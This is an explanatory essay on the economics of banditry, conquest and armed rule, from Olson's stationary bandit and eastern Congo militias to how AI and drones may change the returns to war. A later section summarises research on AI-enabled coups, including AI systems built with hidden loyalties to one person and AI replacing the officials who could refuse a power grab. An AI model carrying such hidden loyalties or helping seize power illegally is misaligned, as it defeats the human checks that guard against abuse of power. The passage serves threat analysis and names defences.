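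The outcome is even worse if everyone knows when the ruler will leave. People expect the ruler to take everything in the last year, so they plant nothing. The ruler then has nothing to lose by taking everything the year before. People foresee that too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year until the arrangement fails in the present. Olson thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they wished their king a long life. He also thought hereditary succession could benefit them, even though the king's son was almost never the most able candidate, because a king who cares about his heirs has a longer horizon.

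A stationary bandit may also pay for roads or ditches, but for too few of them. At a tax rate of 50 percent, a ditch that costs 10 and adds 15 to the harvest would earn the ruler only 7.5, so the ruler would not dig it. The ditch would have to add more than 20. Olson called the ruler's stake in the subjects' output an encompassing interest, and compared the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters cattle rather than to a wolf that hunts elk.

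A ruling group that also earns an ordinary living takes less. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved this for a majority that governs in its own interest. Suppose the rulers of the valley earn 20 percent of the income that remains after tax. Their total income is

100(1 − t) × (t + 0.2(1 − t))

and their best tax rate falls to 37.5 percent. A higher tax would bring in more revenue, but they would lose more from their own farms. The table gives the result for other shares.

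| Rulers' share of untaxed income | Best tax rate | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5 |
| 40% | 16.7% | 83.3 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 |

In the last row, the rulers take nothing for themselves. McGuire and Olson call such a group "super-encompassing". The 50 percent threshold depends on how output responds to taxes in this example, and would differ in a valley where people cut back more or less sharply.

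Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising firm, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. Olson allowed for rulers with expensive ambitions, and observed that the Soviet Union's dictators spent a large part of its output on theirs. A ruler who wants a bigger army needs revenue, and so still has a reason to keep people productive. But this reason may matter little to a ruler who wants to remake society or destroy imagined enemies, even if the harvest suffers.

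### Armed groups that tax in eastern Congo

Olson's theory is hard to test on the origins of old states, because states created most of the records. In eastern Congo, the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s, and dozens of armed groups have since ruled villages there. One of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and controlled 108 villages. It had an anthem, held censuses, punished theft and collected a monthly tax from 38,480 adults.

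In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) reconstructed the history of 239 such villages and their 411 mines from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each one, interviewing households and working with local elders to establish who had controlled the village each year. Villagers may have forgotten or misdated some events, but two sudden changes in world prices make it possible to see what attracted armed groups.

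In 2000, the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram after Sony announced the PlayStation 2. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, reaching up to six times its earlier level by 2012. Gold is easier for miners to hide than coltan. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, which porters carry out in heavy sacks, while a day's gold weighs a few grams and miners sometimes swallow it.

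Armed groups responded to the coltan boom by settling at the mines, taxing sacks of coltan as they left and providing security. Doubling the world price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations, and the effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders could export the coltan. When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. They sold work permits and taxed the food markets, and some set up offices to collect the money. Doubling the gold price raised an index of armed control and protection in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

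These effects are moderate, and the groups arrived by force. The share of coltan areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. The same price increase led first to violence and then to a kind of government, as groups fought for places worth ruling. This adds to the rapacity effect, since a study that counts only attacks would miss what the winners did afterwards.

Villagers gained from some stationary bandits but not from others. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Compared with villages without a ruler, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under local or regional militias and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units running protection rackets on their own account. It was no higher under groups that represented foreign interests or ethnic groups from elsewhere. Militias might have chosen villages that were about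 to prosper, so Sánchez de la Sierra also looked at what happened when a peace agreement made many groups leave, and found the same difference between militias and outsiders.

Part of the explanation may be that militia members cared about the villagers, whom many had taken up arms to protect. Shared ethnicity cannot be the whole reason, because army soldiers were about as unlikely as members of the outside groups to share the village chief's ethnicity. In any case, a group can protect a village from other thieves and then take everything the village gains from being safer.

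### Bandits who lost their tax base

A 2009 military campaign comes closer to a direct test of the role of time horizons. The Congolese army drove the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, out of villages the group had been taxing and into the surrounding forest, but was too weak to guard all the villages. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, found that the rebels then began to pillage the people they had taxed. In each affected village, the yearly risk of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, that of rape by 18 and that of plunder by 10. The attacks continued for four to five years.

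The rebels seem to have been after plunder, rather than revenge or control of the villages they had lost. They avoided places where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out who had something worth stealing. Other rebel groups in the region did not become more violent at the time. A villager told the researchers that armed men who will not control a place for long prefer to pillage, because "there is nothing for them to save."

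The rebels had also lost their income, so some may have robbed because they were hungry. Hunger does not explain why they had earlier taken only the tax when they could have taken more. The average village had paid the rebels about $17,900 a year. After the campaign, it paid state officers less, about $10,600 in unofficial taxes, but the villagers were much less safe.

Henn and colleagues found no such increase in violence in villages that the state had regained a few years earlier by negotiating the Sun City peace agreement with rebels. But the agreement gave rebel leaders positions in the army, and the state could not commit itself to refusing later groups the same. New armed groups formed in the following years, apparently because rebellion had turned out to be a way to get such a position.

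### Subjects who can leave

Even a ruler who expects a long reign may choose a tax of 50 percent. People who can move have some protection. Suppose a neighbouring valley taxes at 30 percent and moving there costs a tenth of a person's output. Someone who moves keeps 60 percent, so the first ruler cannot tax above 40 percent without losing everyone. Cutting the tax to 40 percent lowers the ruler's income only from 25 to 24, but the people who stay keep 36 instead of 25. Being able to move can therefore help subjects a great deal even when moving is expensive, and the ruler loses so little income that a wall to keep them in may not be worth building.

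Rebellion can limit taxes in a similar way. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* describes a ruler who has to choose between a high yearly income and a long time in office, because heavy taxes strengthen the opposition. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, for example, accumulated a fortune over more than 30 years as president of Ivory Coast. Suppose the valley's ruler has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year with no tax, and every 10 points of tax lowers that chance by 4 percentage points. At a rate of 50 percent, the ruler can expect to collect about 83 in total. The best rate is about 31 percent, which brings in less each year but about 95 in total.

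Subjects gain when rulers compete by offering lower taxes. The NDC-R set its business tax to compete with the Congolese state's. But rulers can also compete by fighting over the same subjects. Skaperdas's *Warlord Competition* models warlords who take a fixed share of what people produce and use hired fighters to contest the total. When every warlord can attack every other, the waste grows with their number, as in a contest for a fixed prize. When they can attack only their immediate neighbours, they spend half of what they collect on fighters, however many warlords there are.

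Warlords draw their fighters from people who would otherwise produce. Suppose 100 people live in the area, each producer makes 1 unit and gives half of it to a warlord, and it takes half a unit to hire a fighter. The table shows how many people keep producing, with and without an oil field worth 50 units for the warlords to fight over.

| | Producers, no oil | Producers, with oil | Total income, no oil | Total income, with oil |
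|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two warlords | 67 | 33 | 67 | 83 |
| Five, fighting neighbours only | 67 | 33 | 67 | 83 |
| Five, all against all | 56 | 11 | 56 | 61 |
| Ten, all against all | 53 | 5 | 53 | 55 |

With ten warlords, oil worth 50 adds less than 3 to the area's income, because almost everyone who used to grow food now fights over the oil. Foreign aid that warlords can capture has the same effect in the model. Competition among warlords looks so harmful partly because producers in the model cannot move between them, so no warlord has a reason to ask for a smaller share.

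### Keeping little to steal

People who cannot leave or fight back can also defend themselves by owning very little. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies traders and villagers in the interior of west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came from the coast to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns, and villagers could neither outrun them nor catch them afterwards. A boycott works when the weak can move and the strong cannot, as when merchants avoid a city that has robbed them, but here the strong were the mobile side.

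Suppose a caravan can earn 20 by staying at home. If a village has a large stock of ivory, the caravan can earn 40 by trading and 60 by plundering, so it will plunder. Villagers who foresee this keep only what they need to live on. Plunder would then bring just 10, so the caravan stays at home. The villagers are safe, but both sides lose the gains from trade.

Credit solves the problem. The caravan hands over cloth, alcohol and tobacco now, and the villagers hunt the elephants or tap the rubber afterwards. The caravan can still steal only 10, but it can expect 40 when it returns to collect. If its discount factor is above ½, trading on credit is worth more than staying at home. The villagers have a reason to deliver because a caravan they cheat may take whatever it finds. A trader who is owed goods also wants to keep the debtors alive and safe from other caravans, much as a stationary bandit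 wants to protect taxpayers.

Some villages held cattle or slaves, which they could not leave in the forest until a buyer had paid. If plundering such a village brings 30, only a caravan with a discount factor above 0.75 would rather trade on credit. These villages demanded tribute before they would trade. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the trade at 36, which is 6 more than plunder would bring, so it would pay up to 6 in tribute. Leeson interprets the tribute as a risk premium through which patient traders compensated villages for the losses that impatient ones caused.

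The timing fits this account. Travellers seldom mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, and often mentioned it later, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. By the end of the century, legal exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth close to $4 million a year. The evidence comes from about 20 European travellers, many of them traders, who may have written more about the villages where they did business than about villages that caravans had destroyed.

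This defence also limits how rich people can become. It suits goods that nature stores, such as rubber in a tree, but a village with a mill or a herd would have something that a caravan could steal or burn. The defence also did not protect the slaves, whom both sides treated as goods.

### Can a conqueror live off an industrial country?

Empires have often worked like stationary bandits, but many scholars came to believe that conquering a modern country no longer pays, because nationalist resistance would cost the occupier more than it could extract. In 1996, the political scientist Peter Liberman challenged this view by studying five occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in Western Europe and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) examines the argument in detail.

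Liberman found that resistance depends on how ruthless the conqueror is. The Nazis extracted large amounts from Western Europe with little trouble from most of the population. Germany gained less from Belgium in the First World War, and France and Belgium at first gained less from the Ruhr in 1923. Liberman attributed both results to a lack of ruthlessness. Modern societies might even be easier to exploit, because they are richer, cameras and databases help the police as well as the resistance, and people who do not grow their own food have to work or starve.

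This claim covers only the returns from holding a country after it has been conquered. Liberman left out the cost of the war and of any retaliation by other states, and accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once those are counted. Brooks adds that the sample favours the conqueror. It includes only countries that an invader defeated and tried to extract something from, and a population that surrenders quickly may also be easier to rule. The sample can't show, for example, what holding Britain would have cost the Nazis, because they never conquered it.

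The Soviet case fits Liberman's argument least well. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany soon after the war, but it later paid heavily to prevent unrest among its allies. A 1988 report put its subsidies to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year. A study by RAND, an American research institute, estimated that the whole empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet national income in 1980, nearly two thirds of it in Eastern Europe. The cost of occupation is uncertain because the same troops both faced NATO and discouraged revolt.

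Brooks argues that changes in production since the Second World War have reduced the returns to conquest, even if nobody resists. An invader could once carry off grain and machinery, but a machine may be of little use without the workers who know how to run it. In an economy that depends on skills, the most valuable people are often the ones who can most easily leave, though a fast invader could close the borders before many of them did. Production is also spread across countries. Nike kept its management and research in Oregon and made everything abroad, so an army that conquered one country could not seize both the research and the factories.

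Lost investment is a more lasting problem for the conqueror. Developing new products requires people to risk money for years before they see a return, and a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate the proceeds. Suppose an occupier collects 25 a year in taxes, pays 10 a year for its garrison and has a discount factor of 0.9. If output holds steady, the occupation is worth 150, which would justify a war that cost 60. If investors stay away and output shrinks by 10 percent a year, the taxes no longer cover the garrison after nine years. Even if the occupier leaves then, the occupation is worth only about 51, less than the war cost.

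These arguments are theoretical, and Brooks does not consider any one of them decisive. No one has conquered a knowledge-based economy since the war, so they remain untested. They also apply only to the most advanced countries. An oil field stays in place even if the local people leave, and extracting the oil requires few of their ideas.

### Why rich states leave oil fields alone

In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) ask why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract. They answer that economic growth affects the cost of conquest in two opposite ways. Each soldier from a productive country costs more because they could have produced more at home. But the country also has better equipment, so it needs fewer soldiers for the same job.

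Which effect is larger depends on the kind of technology the country has invested in. Suppose holding an oil field brings in $2 billion a year, and the only cost is what the soldiers holding it would have produced at home.

| | Poor state | Rich state, mainly civilian innovation | Rich state, mainly military innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output per soldier | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
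| Soldiers needed | 100,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Yearly cost | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly profit | $1 billion | −$0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Coe and Markowitz show that countries have invested mainly in civilian innovation since at least 1950. They then used the costs of comparable wars to estimate upper and lower bounds on what the United States and Iraq could each gain by conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves. They chose the Gulf because it is about as tempting a target as exists, and the two countries because their productivity differs so much. In these estimates, higher productivity raised the profit from conquest in some ways and reduced it in others, but on balance it reduced the profit enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's most productive states.

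Conquest may still be profitable for a poor state with cheap soldiers, and Iraq did invade Kuwait in 1990. The conclusion for rich states would change if military technology began to improve faster than civilian technology, for instance because machines could do the work of an occupying army.

### The norm against taking territory

States may also refrain from conquest because they consider it illegitimate or expect others to punish it. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids members to use force against another state's territory. In 2001, the political scientist Mark Zacher argued that governments had come to accept a norm of territorial integrity, and that successful wars of conquest had become rare as a result. Such a norm can expose a conqueror to punishment and also reduce what a seized good yields. If other countries refuse to recognise the new owner of an oil field, companies that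 buy its oil may face sanctions, and few will invest in wells that a foreign court may award to someone else.

In 2020 another political scientist, Dan Altman, found that states had almost stopped trying to conquer whole countries but had tried to seize parts of countries much more often than earlier researchers had recognised. They increasingly chose small areas with few inhabitants and no garrison, took them quickly and hoped that the owner would not go to war. This is a reasonable gamble if a strip of land is worth 5 to its owner and retaking it would cost 10. Altman concluded that states were avoiding actions likely to start a war but were not particularly reluctant to take land.

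Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 partly fits this pattern. It was quick and met little armed resistance, although Crimea is neither small nor empty. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 does not fit, since Russia tried to take far more territory and accepted a major war. In October 2022, 143 members of the UN General Assembly voted to reject Russia's claim to have annexed four more Ukrainian regions, and only five, including Russia, voted against the resolution, but Russia did not withdraw. The prohibition remains in the UN Charter in 2026, but the war in Ukraine is strong evidence that it cannot by itself stop a nuclear-armed state that is willing to accept the consequences.

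Productivity rose and the norm against conquest spread over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decline of conquest. One way to separate their effects is to compare rich and poor states. If high productivity holds rich states back, poor ones should still be tempted, whereas a norm that everyone accepted would restrain both. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait suggests that productivity matters. The coalition that drove Iraq out suggests that the norm does too, though its members also had good reason to keep Iraq from controlling Kuwait's oil.

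## How AI may change the returns to force among states and other human groups

Rich states leave other countries' oil fields alone partly because, as Coe and Markowitz found, a soldier from a productive economy costs a great deal. An army of machines would change that calculation. AI could also change most of the other quantities in the theory of conflict, though not all in the same direction. Most of the literature is forecasting, because no state has yet used robots to occupy another country. Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work.

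### Fighters, luck and the cost of war

In the earlier model of workers and armed bands, there were 10 fighters when the wage was 1 and a unit of capital earned 0.5. If AI raised the earnings of capital to 0.6 and wages stayed the same, there would be 20, because there would be more to steal. If wages also fell by a tenth, there would be about 27. The number also depends heavily on who owns the capital, because workers who received part of its earnings, and lost that income if they joined a band, would have more to give up.

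Drones weaken the link between wages and fighting, since a group that has them needs fewer recruits. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. It notes that, so far, human skill with drones has spread rather than knowledge of AI.

AI's effect on decisiveness is harder to predict. Better reconnaissance and targeting could make battles depend less on luck, which in the theory means a higher m and more waste. But in *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) expects encounters between automated forces to be chaotic, which would lower m. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones to wear each other down.

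A lead in the most advanced AI may also bring only a small lead in weapons. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's army runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's advanced data-centre chips. If such systems are good enough for most battlefield jobs, a country with far more computing power may gain little advantage there.

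The balance between attack and defence could also shift in either direction. Cheap drones help an attacker against anything large and fixed. For nuclear weapons, however, Fearon expects the defender to keep the advantage. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state could never realistically test a plan to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a single strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with a huge economic lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

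Automation could reduce the losses from war for the side that uses machines. When a war over the spring meant losses of 10 for each village, both preferred any division that gave A between 40 and 60 to war. If machines did the fighting and each side's losses fell to 2, the range would shrink to between 48 and 52, leaving little room for mistakes. If only A had machines, so that A's losses were 2 and B's were 20, A could demand up to 70. In that case, as Lindsay notes, AI may lead to more coercion and less war, provided that both sides know how strong A has become. But many military uses of AI depend on secrecy and surprise, so A may lose its advantage if it reveals what its machines can do.

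Sending robots instead of soldiers also makes it harder to tell how determined a state is. A state that sends soldiers shows that it cares enough about the dispute to let some of them die, whereas a state that sends robots may be either determined or afraid of casualties. An opponent therefore has a reason to attack civilians to find out which is true. Lindsay cites a study by Gartzke and Walsh, which found that militants in Pakistan who came under drone attack tended to carry out more attacks on civilians. A war that seems almost harmless to the side with the machines may therefore turn out to do serious harm, although that side's leaders may not suffer it themselves.

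### Occupation by machine

An occupier has to pay for its garrison every year, so automation could matter more after a conquest than during it. In his slides *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke says a state can make what it wants, buy it or take it. Machines that patrol streets and watch a population make taking cheaper, and he warns of a possible "second colonial era" for countries that cannot protect themselves from military robots.

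The table shows illustrative figures for a province with an oil field. The invader's discount factor is 0.9, so an income of $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion today.

| Illustrative figures, $ billion | Human armies on both sides | Only the invader has an automated army | Both sides have automated forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income from the field | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Yearly cost of holding it | 8 | 3 | 5 |
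| Value today of holding it | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Cost of taking it | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Profit | −10 | 50 | −30 |

Most of the improvement in the second column comes from the lower cost of the garrison. Saving $1 billion a year on holding the province is worth as much as saving $10 billion on the invasion. In the third column, the inhabitants also have drones and use them against pipelines and patrols, so conquest is worth less than it was with human armies. The danger of conquest is therefore greatest while only some countries have automated forces.

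Other countries' reactions can also cancel the gain. If sanctions halved the income from the field in the second column, the invader would earn $2 billion a year after paying for the garrison, just enough to repay the cost of the invasion.

Gartzke expected wealth that depends on ideas to resist seizure, because an occupier cannot force people to have good ones. Brooks made a similar point about skilled workers, who can leave. AI could weaken this protection if machines do the skilled work, since a conqueror would no longer need engineers to cooperate. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) suggests that a country's output, innovation and military power may stop depending on the size, health and skill of its population. More of a country's wealth would then consist of factories, power stations and computers. It is unclear whether an invader could capture these in working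 order, and for computers it looks doubtful.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Olson's stationary bandit leaves people part of their output because they produce what the bandit taxes. Suppose a ruler takes half of all output, and a school costs 10 and raises what people produce by a quarter. If people produce 100, the school brings the ruler 12.5 and is worth building. If machines do most of the work and people produce only 20, the school brings in 2.5 and is not worth building. The ruler still gains when the country's total output grows, but most of that output now comes from machines.

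Carvalho applies this reasoning to democracy. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely because strikes and riots threatened their safety and their factories. If AI and robots replaced workers, a strike would do the owners little harm. Rich families might even stop selling goods and use their robots to make what they want for themselves, leaving the state with few transactions to tax. Carvalho presents this as an extreme outcome to guard against, not the most likely one.

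Carvalho cites evidence from Beraja and colleagues that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases help suppress further unrest. China also exports this technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. These findings show that AI can make repression more effective when a government already has police and soldiers, but not that AI can replace them.

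In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to seize power. Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 percent. If AI systems replace all but three of them, the chance rises to about 73 percent.

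Davidson and colleagues worry about three ways AI could help someone stage a coup. A head of state could deploy military AI systems openly loyal to one person. A developer could hide such a loyalty in systems that others later use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

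A plot of this kind is easier to stop if many groups have equally good AI. Carvalho thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which matched leading American models at a lower cost. But competition between AI companies would not restore workers' bargaining power. If cheap AI can do workers' jobs, owners of capital no longer need the workers, however many companies sell the AI.

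### Why war is hard to automate

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) gives the main reason to doubt that automated armies will make conquest easy. AI has succeeded in commerce because businesses can collect large amounts of reliable data and agree on what they want. Both depend on stable institutions, such as technical standards, contracts and courts. War disrupts these institutions, and enemies feed false data to each other's systems and fight in ways those systems have not encountered.

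Lindsay draws on an older dispute about automated defence. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for a battle that could not be rehearsed, against targets and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

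Part of Lindsay's argument is out of date. In 2023 he regarded existing AI as a tool for prediction and AGI as science fiction, and thought people still had to decide what to do with the predictions. Developers now build AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But an agent in a war would still face an enemy trying to deceive it. The Ukrainian systems fit Lindsay's account fairly well, since they do narrow jobs for which an army can collect plenty of examples.

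His argument is also much less reassuring about coups and repression. He expects AI to work best where institutions are strong and those in charge agree on their aims, and he names censorship and surveillance by authoritarian governments as a particularly good fit. A secret police force has registers, cameras and years of records on the people it watches. An occupying army is somewhere in between, since it may inherit the defeated government's files, but people who hate the occupier can avoid the cameras, lie to officials and cut the cables. AI therefore seems more likely to help governments repress people at home than conquer territory abroad.

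### Chips as a prize and a target

The computing power that AI needs, usually called compute, is a rival good, but the finished model is non-rival. It is a file of numbers that a spy can copy without an invasion, and the owner would lose only the advantage of exclusive use, as with the recipe for Lycra.

Governments can also exclude others from chips without using force. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's military modernisation. Gupta and Reddie argue that such controls offer less protection than they seem to, since Chinese companies trained strong models on chips that the rules allowed. Rivals also sometimes bargain over compute. In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for part of the revenue.

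In 2026 several countries attacked data centres. On 2 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third site in Bahrain, according to Flora's *Data center, non solo energia e acqua* (2026). The United States and Israel struck data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* (2026). In late September, Russia began hitting data centres in Ukraine, and about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv lost service. Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company.

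Connor Martin examined these attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Russians had trouble making payments, sending emails and finding their way around. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ukraine then hit another data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Martin expected little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind the United States and China.

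Data centres are easy to hit because they are big, immobile and hard to hide. Developers originally planned a ten-square-mile campus for one AI project in the Emirates, though the project is now reportedly under review. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) explains that an attacker can disable a site by damaging its power or cooling, even if the servers are intact. Futurism's *Iran Is Bombing Data Centers in Retaliation* mentions exposed turbines and air-conditioning units as weak points. At Amazon's sites, water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage. In September the company said it could not restore data held only at two of the facilities, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups.

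Capturing a data centre and running it is much harder than destroying it. The captor needs ground troops, then electricity, cooling, spare parts, network connections and people who know the system. The owner may wreck the machines before leaving, and the chips lose value as better ones appear. Suppose a site would earn its owner $4 billion this year and $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion in the next three years, after which it would be obsolete. An invader spends $5 billion to take it, finds half the machines destroyed and needs a year to restart the rest. The invader will then earn $3 billion from the site. A drone attack that costs $0.1 billion could deny the owner the whole $10 billion.

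A state that cares about relative strength can gain by destroying a rival's resources. Suppose two states each have 20 units of compute, and their chances of winning a contest depend on compute under the ratio form with m = 1. Either can raise its chance from a half to two thirds by doubling its own compute or by destroying half of the other's. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe a similar choice between expanding a state's own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers and reducing its rival's. The state can target whichever input is scarcest, since chips are useless without power.

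Earlier models of division under anarchy implied that people have less reason to attack when an attack would destroy most of the contested good. That holds only if the attacker wants to use the good. An attacker who wants to weaken a rival gains from destroying it, so fragility makes an attack more attractive.

All the attackers of 2026 chose destruction, as this reasoning predicts. But Iran could not land troops in the Emirates, and Ukraine was retaliating for attacks on its own data centres, so these cases do not show what a state would do if it had a real choice. Chip factories might be more worth seizing because they keep producing. Lindsay suggests that TSMC, the leading chipmaker, may make Taiwan more important to the United States. An invader would still need the factories' engineers and foreign suppliers, so here too a rival may find it easier to stop production than to take it over.

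### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead from AI is in the position of the declining state in Powell's model. If it is very patient, it attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy. The table applies this condition to a state with an even chance of winning today and only a 20 percent chance if its rival got AGI first.

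| What the declining state expects | Average fall in its chance of winning | It attacks if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will certainly get a decisive lead | 30 points | 23% |
| The rival has a one-in-five chance of such a lead | 6 points | 6% |
| The rival will certainly lead, but better defences limit the damage | 10 points | 9% |

A nuclear war would probably destroy too much for any expected lead to justify it. But a government might underestimate d because it hopes to keep the fighting limited, or it might overestimate the lead. Karl Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that what matters is what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power, a government that fears AI could disarm it may still strike.

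Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines which conditions would make such an attack more likely. According to a RAND summary in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may make the pressure to act especially strong, or it may discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing they do not know. The newsletter Import AI concludes from this research that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

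Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, but a strike on a data centre would probably only delay the rival. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year equally, and a lead in AI for one would leave the other with 20. A strike that delays the lead by a year saves the weaker state 30, so it is worthwhile only if the strike and any retaliation cost less than that. Covert sabotage might meet this condition, because the victim could have trouble proving who was responsible.

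Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could keep the peace by threatening sabotage. They call the result "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of the most advanced AI could expect rivals to sabotage its projects. If the threat worked, no state could expect to gain a decisive lead, and the reason for a preventive war would disappear.

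This depends on rivals recognising a bid for dominance. A company building a large data centre for ordinary customers may look much the same as one preparing to overtake everyone else. A state that strikes too early starts the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent, but if it waits too long, its rival may already have the lead. The victim may also respond to sabotage with ordinary weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint and mutual assurance instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against other countries' AI-enabled forces. This approach corresponds to the third row of the table, in which a state that can cope with falling behind has less reason to attack.

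The leader could also share some of its advantage with a rival. Handing over a copy of a model is more convincing than promising to share future income, because the leader cannot take the copy back. But the copy will soon be out of date, and the rival would then have to rely on a promise to get the next one.

Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, but a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide its progress. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on markings or separate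 hardware to distinguish military from civilian AI. Jervis's work on the security dilemma supports this idea.

Great powers might also be drawn into a war that begins elsewhere. Kempkey and colleagues break this risk into four factors: the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that diplomats fail to stop. They give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. If there were 60 wars a year, great powers backed opposite sides in 10 percent of them, 5 percent of those escalated, and diplomats stopped 95 percent of the escalations, we would expect 0.015 great-power wars a year. If AI shortened the time for decisions and diplomats stopped only 90 percent, the risk would double.

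Researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues think more such wars would probably raise the risk of great-power conflict as AI advances, but stress that they are judging only the direction of the effect, not its size. They also expect smaller wars to speed up the arms race by showing what AI weapons can do. Such demonstrations could also be calming, because governments that have seen each other's weapons in use are less likely to disagree about who would win.

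### What would stay scarce

Carvalho acknowledges that AI may instead bring extraordinary abundance. If Hume was right, people would then stop guarding the goods that became plentiful. But machines cannot make more land in the centre of a city or a second mountain pass. They could build more power stations, but a unit of electricity that runs a data centre cannot also heat a home. AI also adds to the demand for electricity, water and land.

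Such goods could become a larger part of what people fight over. Suppose people always spend a fifth of their income on land. If AI raised incomes tenfold, the value of land would also rise tenfold. In a simple contest model, spending on arms would rise by the same factor, so it would take up the same share of income as before. But richer people have more to lose in a war, which gives both sides a reason to settle.

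Abundance also makes some bargains harder. One party can often get another to give up a disputed good by offering something in return, but only if the other party wants what is offered. People who already have all the cars and clothes they can use will not give up a valued piece of land for more of them.

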